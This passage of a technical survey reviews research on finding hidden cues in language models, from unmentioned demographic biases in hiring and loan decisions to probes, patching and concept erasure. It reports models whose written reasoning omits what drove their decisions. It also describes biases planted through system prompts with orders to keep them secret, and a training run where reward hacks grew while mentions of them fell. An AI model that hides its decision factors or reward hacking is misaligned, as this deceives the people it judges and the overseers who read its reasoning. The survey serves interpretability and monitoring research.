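Claude Sonnet 4 rejected an application from a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 when he was Caucasian and approved it when he was African American. In the reasoning for the rejection, the income was "exceptionally high for a janitor" and a possible sign of fraud, while in the reasoning for the approval, the same income was strong. Of all the decisions that flipped with ethnicity, only 1.7 percent had reasoning that cited it.

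A single flip proves little, because these models choose their words partly at random and may decide differently when they get the same text twice. But random flips should go in both directions about equally often. McNemar's test therefore ignores the pairs with matching decisions and compares the two kinds of flip. If b decisions flip one way and c the other, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

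Suppose a model approves 60 applications only with the feature and 30 only without it. The statistic is 30²/90, or 10. If flips in both directions were equally likely, a value this high would occur with a probability of about 0.0016. That would be convincing if only one feature were tested, but with 50 features the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/50, or 0.001, and the feature does not pass the test. A split of 61 to 29 would have passed, with a p-value of about 0.0007.

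The researchers use the difference between the two approval rates to measure how much the feature matters, since the statistic does not show this. If the 90 flips came from 1,000 pairs, the difference is 30/1,000, or 3 percentage points. If they came from 2,000 pairs, it is 1.5 percentage points.

The researchers run the test after every stage, which gives a useless feature several chances to pass by luck. To compensate, they make the early thresholds much stricter. After a fraction t of the data, the threshold is

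2 × (1 − Φ(z / √t)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that corresponds to the final threshold. If the final threshold is 0.001, a feature needs a p-value below about 0.000003 to pass halfway through. Only a strong effect can end the test early. The researchers also give up on a feature once its chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1 percent. Together, the two rules save about a third of the computation.

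### What the seven models left out

The search produced 52 findings, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and an average of 3.4. There are fewer distinct cues than findings, because different ways of signaling the same thing, such as pronouns and first names, count separately. Forty-six findings concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and all of these favored women or minorities. Earlier researchers had found the gender and race effects on the same résumés by choosing those attributes in advance. The other six findings involve cues that nobody had chosen in advance.

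| Cue | Task | Effect on approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish ability | Hiring | QwQ-32B +4.0 |
| English proficiency | Loans | Gemma 3 27B +4.8, Gemma 3 12B +3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash +2.1 |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B +4.4, Gemma 3 12B +3.3 |

The job was in software engineering at Meta, and its description did not ask for Spanish. To test whether the cue was knowledge of any second language, Arcuschin and colleagues also tried French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 pairs for each. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect and Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. The researchers suspect that Spanish works partly as a sign of ethnicity. None of these differences passed the full set of tests, so the evidence is only suggestive.

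The size of the effects deserves some caution. For 17 of the 52 findings, the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero, which looks odd for effects that passed such a strict test. The likely reason is that the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two independent groups. This ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide. A more serious problem is that with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, the method can reliably detect only effects of about 4 to 5 points. Smaller effects pass mainly when chance has inflated them, so the published figures may be too high. (Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds, because their filters remove borderline cases, but such filters tend to have the opposite effect on the estimates that survive.)

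Many small effects must also have gone undetected. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewrote the applications three times for nine features and tested them on Gemma 3 12B without the filters. Four of the features had been findings for other models, and these raised approvals by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The other five, such as willingness to relocate, had not been findings, yet they raised approvals by 0.9 to 3.1 points. So a feature's absence from the list of findings is not evidence that a model ignores it.

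The written reasoning did reveal the largest effects. Good English raised interview rates by 21.5 points in one test, and the model cited it in 79 percent of its responses. Living near the job raised them by 20 points, and the reasoning cited location every time. But the 30 percent threshold makes the reasoning look more complete than it is, because a feature cited in a third of the flipped decisions counts as mentioned even though the reasoning omits it in the other two thirds.

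Counting mentions can also miss cues that a model mentions but dismisses. On the admissions task, Grok 4.1 Fast had no unmentioned cues because it commented on applicants' backgrounds so often. For the feature of belonging to a perceived minority, it cited race in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. On loans, Grok sometimes wrote that demographics were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a remark counts as a mention and can remove the feature from the search, even if the feature affects the decision.

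### Planted biases

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B through its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. In each run, they told the model to approve or reject applications based on one of 20 features. They told it to keep the bias secret in half of the 80 runs and to state it openly in the other half. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases (85 percent) and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini misclassified related words in ordinary financial reasoning as mentions of the feature.

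This is a good test of the later steps, but an easy one. The instructions were to "always" approve or reject, which should have a far larger effect than the 3 or 4 points typical of the natural findings. The researchers also chose the 20 features from those that the method had already proposed. The 85 percent therefore doesn't account for cues that o3 would not have proposed, and the share of natural cues that the method finds could be much lower.

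### Whether reasoning training helps

In an earlier experiment with hints, James Chua and Owain Evans found that reasoning models mentioned the hint 59 percent of the time, compared with only 7 percent for other models. This suggests that training a model to reason makes its explanations more complete. Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether this also holds for natural cues by comparing two models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had ordinary fine-tuning on example responses.

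| Loan task | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a significant effect | 99 | 107 |
| Of these, cited often enough to count as mentioned | 96 (97.0%) | 104 (97.2%) |
| Unmentioned | 3 | 3 |

The two models were practically equal, but they left out some different cues. Both favored minority applicants without mentioning it. Only QwQ-32B also favored women, and only the other model favored a formal tone. The researchers suggest that a model can easily recognize and repeat a hint because it is stated explicitly, while its response to a name or a tone is spread through what it has learned. The comparison shows that success with hints need not carry over to the cues a model picks up from data. It covers only one pair of models, one task and three findings each, so it can't establish that training in reasoning never helps.

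### Training on the explanation

Written reasoning can become less informative if training rewards or penalizes what it contains. To estimate this effect, Google analyzed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The results concern reward hacks rather than cues in a text. A reward hack is a way of earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

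If the 26 percent reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the words in its reasoning would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

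If training penalizes a model for writing about a hack, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the hack or by no longer mentioning it. Only the second option keeps the hack's reward, so training can easily favor it. The model does not need to intend any deception, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

Reasoning that doesn't mention hacking then becomes weaker evidence that a solution is honest. Suppose half of all solutions are hacks, and the reasoning behind honest solutions never mentions hacking. At the start of Google's run, a solution whose reasoning didn't mention hacking would have had a 10 percent chance (0.112/1.112) of being a hack. By the end, the chance would have been 27 percent (0.364/1.364). The same could happen with superficial cues. If a company penalized a hiring model for mentioning applicants' names, the model might stop mentioning them in its explanations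 but still use them in its decisions.

### When a model needs its reasoning

In a 2025 paper, Scott Emmons and colleagues made the best case for reading a model's reasoning. They distinguish reasoning that rationalizes an answer from reasoning that the model needs to compute it. If a task is too hard to solve without writing out intermediate steps, a model will struggle to hide those steps from a reader. On this view, the experiments with hints understate the value of written reasoning, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out.

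Most superficial cues resemble the hints in this respect, because recognizing a formal tone, a negation word or a familiar kind of name takes no intermediate steps. Even in a hard task, the reasoning can include every calculation the model needs but omit what influenced a judgment along the way, such as whether a janitor's high income is reassuring or suspicious. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models judged sources by how methodical they sounded and hardly responded to whether the sources' statistics were possible. They did so whether they reasoned first or answered immediately, so the cue already had its effect before the reasoning began.

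The argument is stronger for cues that a model has to work out, such as a pattern that links several parts of a long document. Even for these cues, how long it remains useful depends on developers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that readable reasoning may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Constantin (September 2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. If a model can do more of a task without writing anything down, its text will include fewer of the steps it needs.

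## Probing for cues inside the model

A cue can affect a model's answer only by changing the model's activations, even if the model's written reasoning leaves the cue out. Researchers can record the activations of any open model, including classifiers such as BERT that don't generate text. To find out whether the activations contain information about a particular property of the text, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that property from the activations.

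### How a probe works

Suppose someone wants to know whether a fine-tuned NLI model represents negation in the hypothesis.

1. Run a few thousand sentence pairs through the model and record its activations at one layer. This gives a list of numbers h for each pair (768 of them for BERT-base).
2. Label each pair 1 if the hypothesis contains a negation word and 0 if it does not.
3. Fit a linear classifier on some of the pairs, P(negation) = σ(w · h + b), where σ turns any number into a probability. Only w and b change. The model stays as it is.
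4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining pairs and compare it with always guessing the more common label.

The list w describes a direction in the space of activations. The further h lies along it, the more strongly the probe predicts that the hypothesis contains a negation.

The second step limits how useful a probe is for finding unknown cues, because someone must name a cue before anyone can label it. Nobody would have thought to train a probe for triple spaces, for example. The code that UNMASK writes could supply the labels with little effort, but only for cues that a language model has already proposed. Even when someone already suspects a cue, a probe's accuracy is easy to misread.

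### Accuracy that comes from the probe itself

A flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes had to classify each word as one of 45 parts of speech. In a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

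| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The large probe is a tenth of a point more accurate on the real tags, but it can also memorize nearly any other set of tags. The first layer gives slightly higher accuracy but lower selectivity, because it is closer to the input words, so a probe there can more easily identify each word and recall its usual tag.

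*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task always gives "love" the same random tag, while in real sentences the word can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorization, which is nothing like language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that was the most selective by another check reached 74.5 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective. The paper's explanation is that the activations record which word is present, so success on random tags need not come from the probe.

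A probe is almost guaranteed to score highly when the cue is a single word, such as "never". Any model that can tell words apart has activations from which a probe can recover that word, both before and after fine-tuning.

### Probes with shortcuts of their own

Like any classifier fitted to labeled data, a probe can pick up superficial cues. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, documented this for probes that detect harmful requests in the activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on test data from the same sources as their training data. But a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, trained with one collection of harmful questions, recognized fewer than 1 percent of the harmful requests in two other collections.

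To see what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B still classed 79 percent of one such set as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests, the probe correctly classed 96 percent of them as harmless. It had apparently learned how the harmful requests in its training data were phrased. The probes also reacted to vocabulary, wrongly flagging 40 to 80 percent of innocent questions that contained violent words, such as how to kill a Python process.

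Although these probes failed, the models may still represent harmfulness in a way that a probe trained on other data would detect. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes deception probes that also seem to learn spurious correlations, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) makes the same point about image models.

The most likely mistake in probing for a suspected cue is to detect the label instead. In MNLI, "never" goes with contradiction, so a probe for "never" could score well by detecting that the model is about to answer "contradiction". A control from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests a remedy. Its probes predict whether activations taken from a model's reasoning will help it solve a task, and they could do well just by detecting how far along in the reasoning the activations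 come from. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A similar control for "never" would shuffle the cue labels among pairs with the same NLI label. A probe that detects only the NLI label would do just as well with the shuffled cue labels.

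### Information the model does not need

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the model represents the property, not that it relies on it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a property useless for the task. They kept only the MNLI pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, which left 69,652 pairs for training. Tense can't help predict the label here because it never varies. They trained one model on these pairs and another on an equally large random sample of MNLI, then probed each model for tense, using separate sentences in both tenses. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects are all singular, and again with pairs whose objects are all singular. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of their models, an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions. Guessing would give 50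 percent.

| Property | Model trained on ordinary pairs | Model trained where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Most of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When the models started with random embeddings instead, accuracy for tense fell to about 63 percent, but again it hardly mattered whether tense had varied in the training data. In another test, the label depended only on whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the label. Smaller models retained less of this information, perhaps because they had less room for it.

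None of these models was a transformer like BERT, which starts fine-tuning with far more knowledge of language. If anything, that should make unused information more common. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) found that fine-tuning mainly changes BERT's top layers and does not remove linguistic features. This fits McCoy and colleagues' suspicion that BERT still represented subjects and objects when it failed on HANS. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that probes should not be used to pinpoint what a model relies on. To test whether a model relies on a feature, one has to change its activations, for instance by erasing the direction that the probe found, and see whether its answers change.

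### Predicting which cue a model will adopt

Probing is more promising when used before fine-tuning. If a model tends to adopt whichever helpful feature it can extract most easily, measuring how easily it can extract each feature should predict which cues it will pick up.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested this with pairs of features. The target feature t always determines the label. The cue s accompanies t in most training examples, but in some it occurs without t, and these counterexamples reveal that s alone is not enough. Accuracy would be a poor measure of extractability, because a classifier may eventually detect both features perfectly. The researchers used minimum description length (MDL), which also counts the effort. They train a classifier on a small block of examples, let it predict the next block, add that block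 to the training data, and so on:

MDL = sum over blocks of −log₂ P(labels of the block | classifier trained on the earlier blocks).

A feature that a classifier learns from a few examples has a low MDL, since only the first blocks take many bits to encode. The ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) is therefore high when the target is easier to extract than the cue.

In a first experiment, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the cue was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is as easy to detect as the cue, the network ignored the cue as soon as 0.1 percent of the training examples were counterexamples. When the target was whether the first number equals the last, which has an MDL about a thousand times that of the cue, the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples.

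The researchers then fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 combinations of a grammatical rule and a cue. One rule was that verbs must agree with their subjects, and the cues included sentence length and the first word. For each combination, the researchers recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model followed the rule almost perfectly. If extractability matters, this share should fall as the ratio rises. The table gives the rank correlation between the share and the ratio, where −1 would mean that the share always falls as the ratio rises.

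| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with pre-trained word embeddings | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

When the target was easier to extract than the cue, the models often learned the right rule without any counterexamples. The MDL of the cue alone predicted the outcome nearly as well for BERT (−0.71) and RoBERTa (−0.73). This is useful for tasks like NLI, where nobody can isolate the target feature and measure it.

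These correlations do not establish that ordinary probes work, for two reasons. First, Lovering and colleagues let the whole model change while it learned to detect each feature, so they measured how quickly fine-tuning picks the feature up. This is closer to the outcome they wanted to predict than a reading of fixed activations would be. Second, for the grammatical rules, they estimated MDL(t) by how hard it is to tell counterexamples from examples with both features. The fine-tuned model has to solve much the same problem, so some of the correlation may come from this overlap. They also say they have not shown that extractability causes the preference.

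*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that RoBERTa learns to represent linguistic features early in pre-training, but needs far more data before it relies on them more than on surface features. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the result to models trained with rewards instead of labeled examples.

### Feature strength

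Researchers directly compared ordinary linear probes with fine-tuning on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In the training data, two features always occurred together. For example, one class contained Spanish code and the other English prose. They then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it followed, which in this example was the language. They did this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features.

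Each feature can be given a strength, much like a chess player's rating, and the difference between two strengths predicts which feature wins and by how much. When the strengths were calculated without a given pair, they still predicted that pair's winner 92 percent of the time for fine-tuned models and 97 percent for probes. Leetspeak (writing "3" for "e" and so on) and language were among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect sycophancy will therefore probably learn a different feature if one correlates with sycophancy in its training data.

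However, probes and fine-tuned models rank features differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.63. A probe's preference depends almost entirely on how far each feature shifts the average activations. Fine-tuned models respond to small planted marks, such as one odd word in a long passage, much more strongly than those shifts would predict. When the prompt named the intended feature, fine-tuned models also usually moved toward using it, while the probes barely changed.

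Part of the mismatch arises because these probes used activations averaged over the passage, which dilutes the effect of a single word. On three larger models, probes that used only the last token's activations, just before the model answers, matched the fine-tuning ranking with correlations of 0.86 to 0.89. So a probe can predict fairly well which cues a model will pick up in fine-tuning, provided it uses the activations from which the model will produce its answer. An AI system carried out most of these experiments, and the researchers think at least one of their conclusions is probably wrong, though they trust the overall picture.

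### Following word overlap through BERT

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, tried to observe a known cue, word overlap, emerging during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT-large on MNLI samples of increasing size and probed the second-to-last layer for the correct answer on both MNLI and HANS pairs. They reasoned that if the model comes to rely on word overlap, the correct answer should become easier to decode from that layer for MNLI but not for HANS.

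They used two kinds of probe. The supervised probe learns from labeled examples. The unsupervised probe is given each question twice, once answered "yes" and once "no", and searches for a direction that gives the two versions opposite truth values. It uses no labels, so it can't learn the task from them. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would give 50.

| Fine-tuning pairs | Supervised, MNLI | Supervised, HANS | Unsupervised, MNLI | Unsupervised, HANS |
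|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 61 | just over 50 | just over 50 |
| 100 | 58 | 68 | 53 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 70 | 69 | about 50 |
| 8,000 | 73 | 58 | 70 | about 50 |
| 16,000 | 86 | 72 | 65 | about 50 |
| 8,000 from MNLI, 8,000 from HANS | 83 | 83 | 84 | 62 |

Before fine-tuning, the probes did no worse on HANS than on MNLI, so the later gap is probably not just because HANS is harder. The gap appears between 1,000 and 8,000 training pairs, mostly in the last five of the 24 layers, and it disappears for the supervised probe when the training data include HANS pairs. These results are consistent with BERT learning to rely on overlap during fine-tuning on MNLI rather than during pretraining.

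The evidence that reliance keeps growing with more data is weaker. The supervised score on HANS falls from 70 to 58 and then rises to 72, and the researchers cannot fully explain the drop. The gap is 15 points at 8,000 pairs and 14 at 16,000. The unsupervised probe is also erratic. Its score of 65 percent is the average of five runs, three of which were close to chance and one of which reached 88 percent.

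With 16,000 pairs, the supervised probe got 72 percent of HANS right, while the model's own answers stayed at chance. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux infer that the model retains relevant knowledge it doesn't use. They may be right, but the HANS sentences come from 30 templates, and a probe trained on some of these sentences could learn which templates go with which answer. The unsupervised probe, which can't learn this, found almost no sign of such knowledge.

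### Does the cue point the same way as the task?

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a way to tell from probes alone whether a model uses a cue. It requires two probes at the same layer, one for the task label with direction w_c and one for the cue with direction w_s. Their alignment is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

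|w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖).

A value of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, so moving along one does not change the other probe's reading. At 1 they coincide, so anything that signals the cue also signals the label. The idea is that a model can represent a cue harmlessly as long as the two directions stay close to perpendicular.

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on data in which 99 percent of the examples contained a cue that agreed with the label. In film reviews, the cue was either capital letters for negative reviews or a prefix naming speaker 1 or speaker 2. In MNLI, it was word overlap. The table shows how much more accurate the models were, in percentage points, on texts where the cue agreed with the label than on texts where it gave no help. It also shows the approximate alignment in the deeper layers during training.

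| Cue | Accuracy gap, Llama | Alignment, Llama | Accuracy gap, Gemma | Alignment, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 51 | 0.26–0.28 | 39 | 0.31–0.34 |
| Speaker prefix | 30 | 0.09–0.15 | 15 | 0.08–0.14 |
| Word overlap | 15 | 0.10–0.15 | 11 | 0.06–0.11 |

A probe can detect the speaker prefix almost perfectly, yet the prefix does less damage than capital letters, and its direction is less aligned with the task direction. Singh takes this as evidence that alignment, unlike a probe's accuracy, shows which cues a model uses.

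The comparison with word overlap does not support this. Overlap has about the same alignment as the prefix, but on Llama the prefix produces a gap twice as large. In a second set of runs with more training data, the prefix's alignment was below 0.01 on both models, yet they still did 14 and 12 points better when they had the prefix to help them. A model can evidently use a cue that has low alignment.

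Singh also changed the training objective to penalize alignment. Accuracy without the cue's help rose for capital letters and overlap but not for the speaker prefix, as expected if the penalty works only where there is alignment to remove. These gains need replication before anyone builds on them, because all four are exactly 10.0 points, which would be a remarkable coincidence across two models and two tasks, and the plots that are supposed to show repeat runs with other random seeds are labeled "illustrative".

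## Removing a cue inside the model

To test whether a model relies on a cue, researchers can change the model's activations by switching off one part of the model, copying in activations from another text, or erasing a direction that a probe has found. Unlike edits to the text, these experiments can also show where in the model the cue takes effect.

### Ablation and patching

BERT, GPT-2 and today's chatbots are all transformers, neural networks whose layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which is the input to later layers.

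Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that does not depend on the input text. Suppose one number in that output averages 10 and rises to 12 when a film review contains a certain actor's name.

| Method | Replacement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zero | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average over many texts | 10 |
| Resample ablation | the value from another, randomly chosen text | usually near 10 |

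Suppose an activation averages 10 and a name in the input raises it to 12. Zero ablation lowers it by 12, so if the output gets worse, the reason may be the loss of the other 10 rather than the 2 that the name added. Mean ablation removes only the 2. However, the average can be a value that never occurs, such as 0 for an activation that is always −1 or 1. Resampling uses real values, but the result depends on which text supplies them, so it takes many repetitions.

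Activation patching is a more controlled kind of resampling, with two texts that differ only in the cue:

1. Run the model on a review that contains the name, and store the activations of one component.
2. Run it on the same review with a neutral name.
3. Run the second review again, but put the stored activations in place of the component's own.
4. Calculate how much of the difference in output returns: (patched − neutral) / (original − neutral).

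If the log odds of "negative" are 3 with the original name, 1 with the neutral name and 2.5 after patching, the component restores 75 percent of the name's effect. Researchers can also copy activations from the neutral review into the original one to test whether the effect disappears. The two tests can give different results, for example when either of two heads is enough to produce the effect. Copying one head's activations into the neutral review then restores the whole effect, but overwriting one head's activations in the original review changes nothing. A refinement called path patching replaces only what one component passes to another, so researchers can follow the cue from step to step.

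### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used these methods in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* to trace a superficial cue through GPT-2, an open model from 2019. The cue was actors' names in film reviews, which they linked to positive or negative labels. Earlier tests, including the one by Bastings and colleagues, had planted artificial tokens that fully determined the label. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* criticizes these as extreme cases and uses milder cues whose effect on the model is known.

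The researchers used path patching to find a few attention heads that respond to the names. These "label heads" push the model toward a label before it has processed the whole review, so the name can influence the prediction regardless of what the reviewer wrote about the film.

Eshuijs and colleagues then turned this finding into an attribution method, head-based token attribution (HTA). An attention head's output is a weighted sum of contributions from individual tokens, so HTA can identify which tokens pushed the model toward a label. They compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients and concluded that it detects the names effectively. They also report that switching off selected heads reduces the model's reliance on the names.

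The researchers had to know the cue beforehand to find the heads, because path patching requires pairs of reviews that differ only in the name. A developer who doesn't suspect actor names would have no reason to write such pairs. Once someone has found the heads, HTA might reveal other tokens that act through them, though these could include legitimate words like "dreadful".

### Erasing a direction

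A cue such as a formal tone may not depend on a few heads that one can switch off. Concept erasure instead removes information about the cue from the activations as a whole. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe for a property and remove the direction w that it uses. If w has length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

They then train another probe on the result, remove its direction too, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common class. If performance on the task is now worse, they infer that the model was using the property.

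The method has two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, since any large change to the activations could do damage. The second gives the erased property back to the model in explicit form and retrains the output layer. If performance does not recover, the erasure removed more than the property.

The table shows the effect of erasing grammatical properties from BERT's final activations. Before erasure, BERT predicted the word at each position with 94 percent accuracy.

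| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
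| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe can easily find where phrases start and end, but erasing that information did not harm BERT's word prediction. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure. This supports the warning by Ravichander and colleagues against inferring that a model uses a property because a probe can find it. The result for parts of speech is convincing because removing random directions did much less damage. But for grammatical relations, the erasure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many would destroy nearly all of its ability to predict words, whichever directions were chosen.

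The harmless erasures are also only limited evidence that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries. The researchers changed only the final activations, so an earlier layer could already have used the boundaries. BERT could also see the word it had to predict in this test. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's original training, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.4.

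*LEACE* (2023) replaces the series of probes with one calculation. It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess about a property exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the property. The method makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the overall average of the activations. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no cue. Amnesic probing removed 22 directions just to erase whether a word ends a phrase.

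The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose a number is 0 in texts without the cue, and −1 or 1 equally often in texts with it. The number's average is 0 in both groups, so LEACE doesn't change it, but a later layer could recover the cue by computing the number's absolute value.

### Losing the task along with the cue

Even perfect erasure removes useful information when the cue correlates with the label. A model that ignores "never" and labels every MNLI pair correctly will still have a higher average internal score for "contradiction" on hypotheses with "never", because more of them are contradictions. LEACE has to make the averages equal, so it removes part of a legitimate score. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points after LEACE was applied. A newer method, SPLINCE, addresses this by preserving the covariance between the activations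 and the task label.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that erasing a cue with probes can lower a model's accuracy even when the cue doesn't help predict the label. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognize contradictions using only MNLI pairs that either all contained a negation word or all lacked one. Negation could not help predict the label in these data, so erasing it should have left accuracy unchanged. Instead, accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure. It would therefore have been wrong to treat the drop in accuracy as proof that the model relied on negation.

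This happens because a probe for the cue also picks up features of the task. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, (task, cue), and the model predicts "contradiction" whenever the first is positive. A clean probe would use the direction (0, 1), but because the cue and the task are correlated, the probe learns (0.6, 0.8). The table shows what erasing that direction does to two contradictions.

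| | Before erasure | After erasure | Prediction after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with the cue | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) | not a contradiction |
| Contradiction without the cue | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) | contradiction |

The model ignored the cue and got both right before the erasure, but afterward its answer depended on the cue. The same thing happened in an experiment where the task was to spot number words and the cue was sentence length. Developers can try to protect the task by stopping the erasure as soon as accuracy drops, but by then a model that had initially ignored length was shifting its predictions by about 25 percentage points when the length changed.

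The second control in amnesic probing might expose such a failure, because giving back the information about negation would not fully restore what the model had lost about contradiction. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking directly, by running any removal method on a model known not to use the cue and confirming that the model still doesn't use it afterward.

### When removal changes little

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a small effect that the model does not rely on the cue. Suppose a model's probability of "contradiction" is

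σ(4a + 4b − 2),

where a is 1 if the hypothesis contains "never", and b is 1 if the two sentences really conflict.

| | Sentences conflict (b = 1) | Sentences do not conflict (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" is active (a = 1) | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| "Never" is removed (a = 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

In a real contradiction, removing "never" lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.88, and the model's answer stays the same. Removing the conflict instead also lowers it to 0.88, so this test cannot distinguish the cue from the legitimate reason. Removing both lowers it to 0.12. But the model gives "never" as much weight as the conflict, and when there is no conflict, the word alone produces a wrong answer.

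Measuring log odds helps here, because removing "never" lowers them by 4 in both columns. It would not help if the model used σ(4 × max(a, b) − 2), because removing either feature would then change nothing if the other was present. A better test uses examples without the legitimate reason, or removes the two features separately and together. Testing combinations soon takes a lot of compute, and the researcher has to know which other feature to remove.

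Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how language models recall facts and found that when one attention layer is ablated, another compensates. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would therefore encourage backups. The paper also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely next word.

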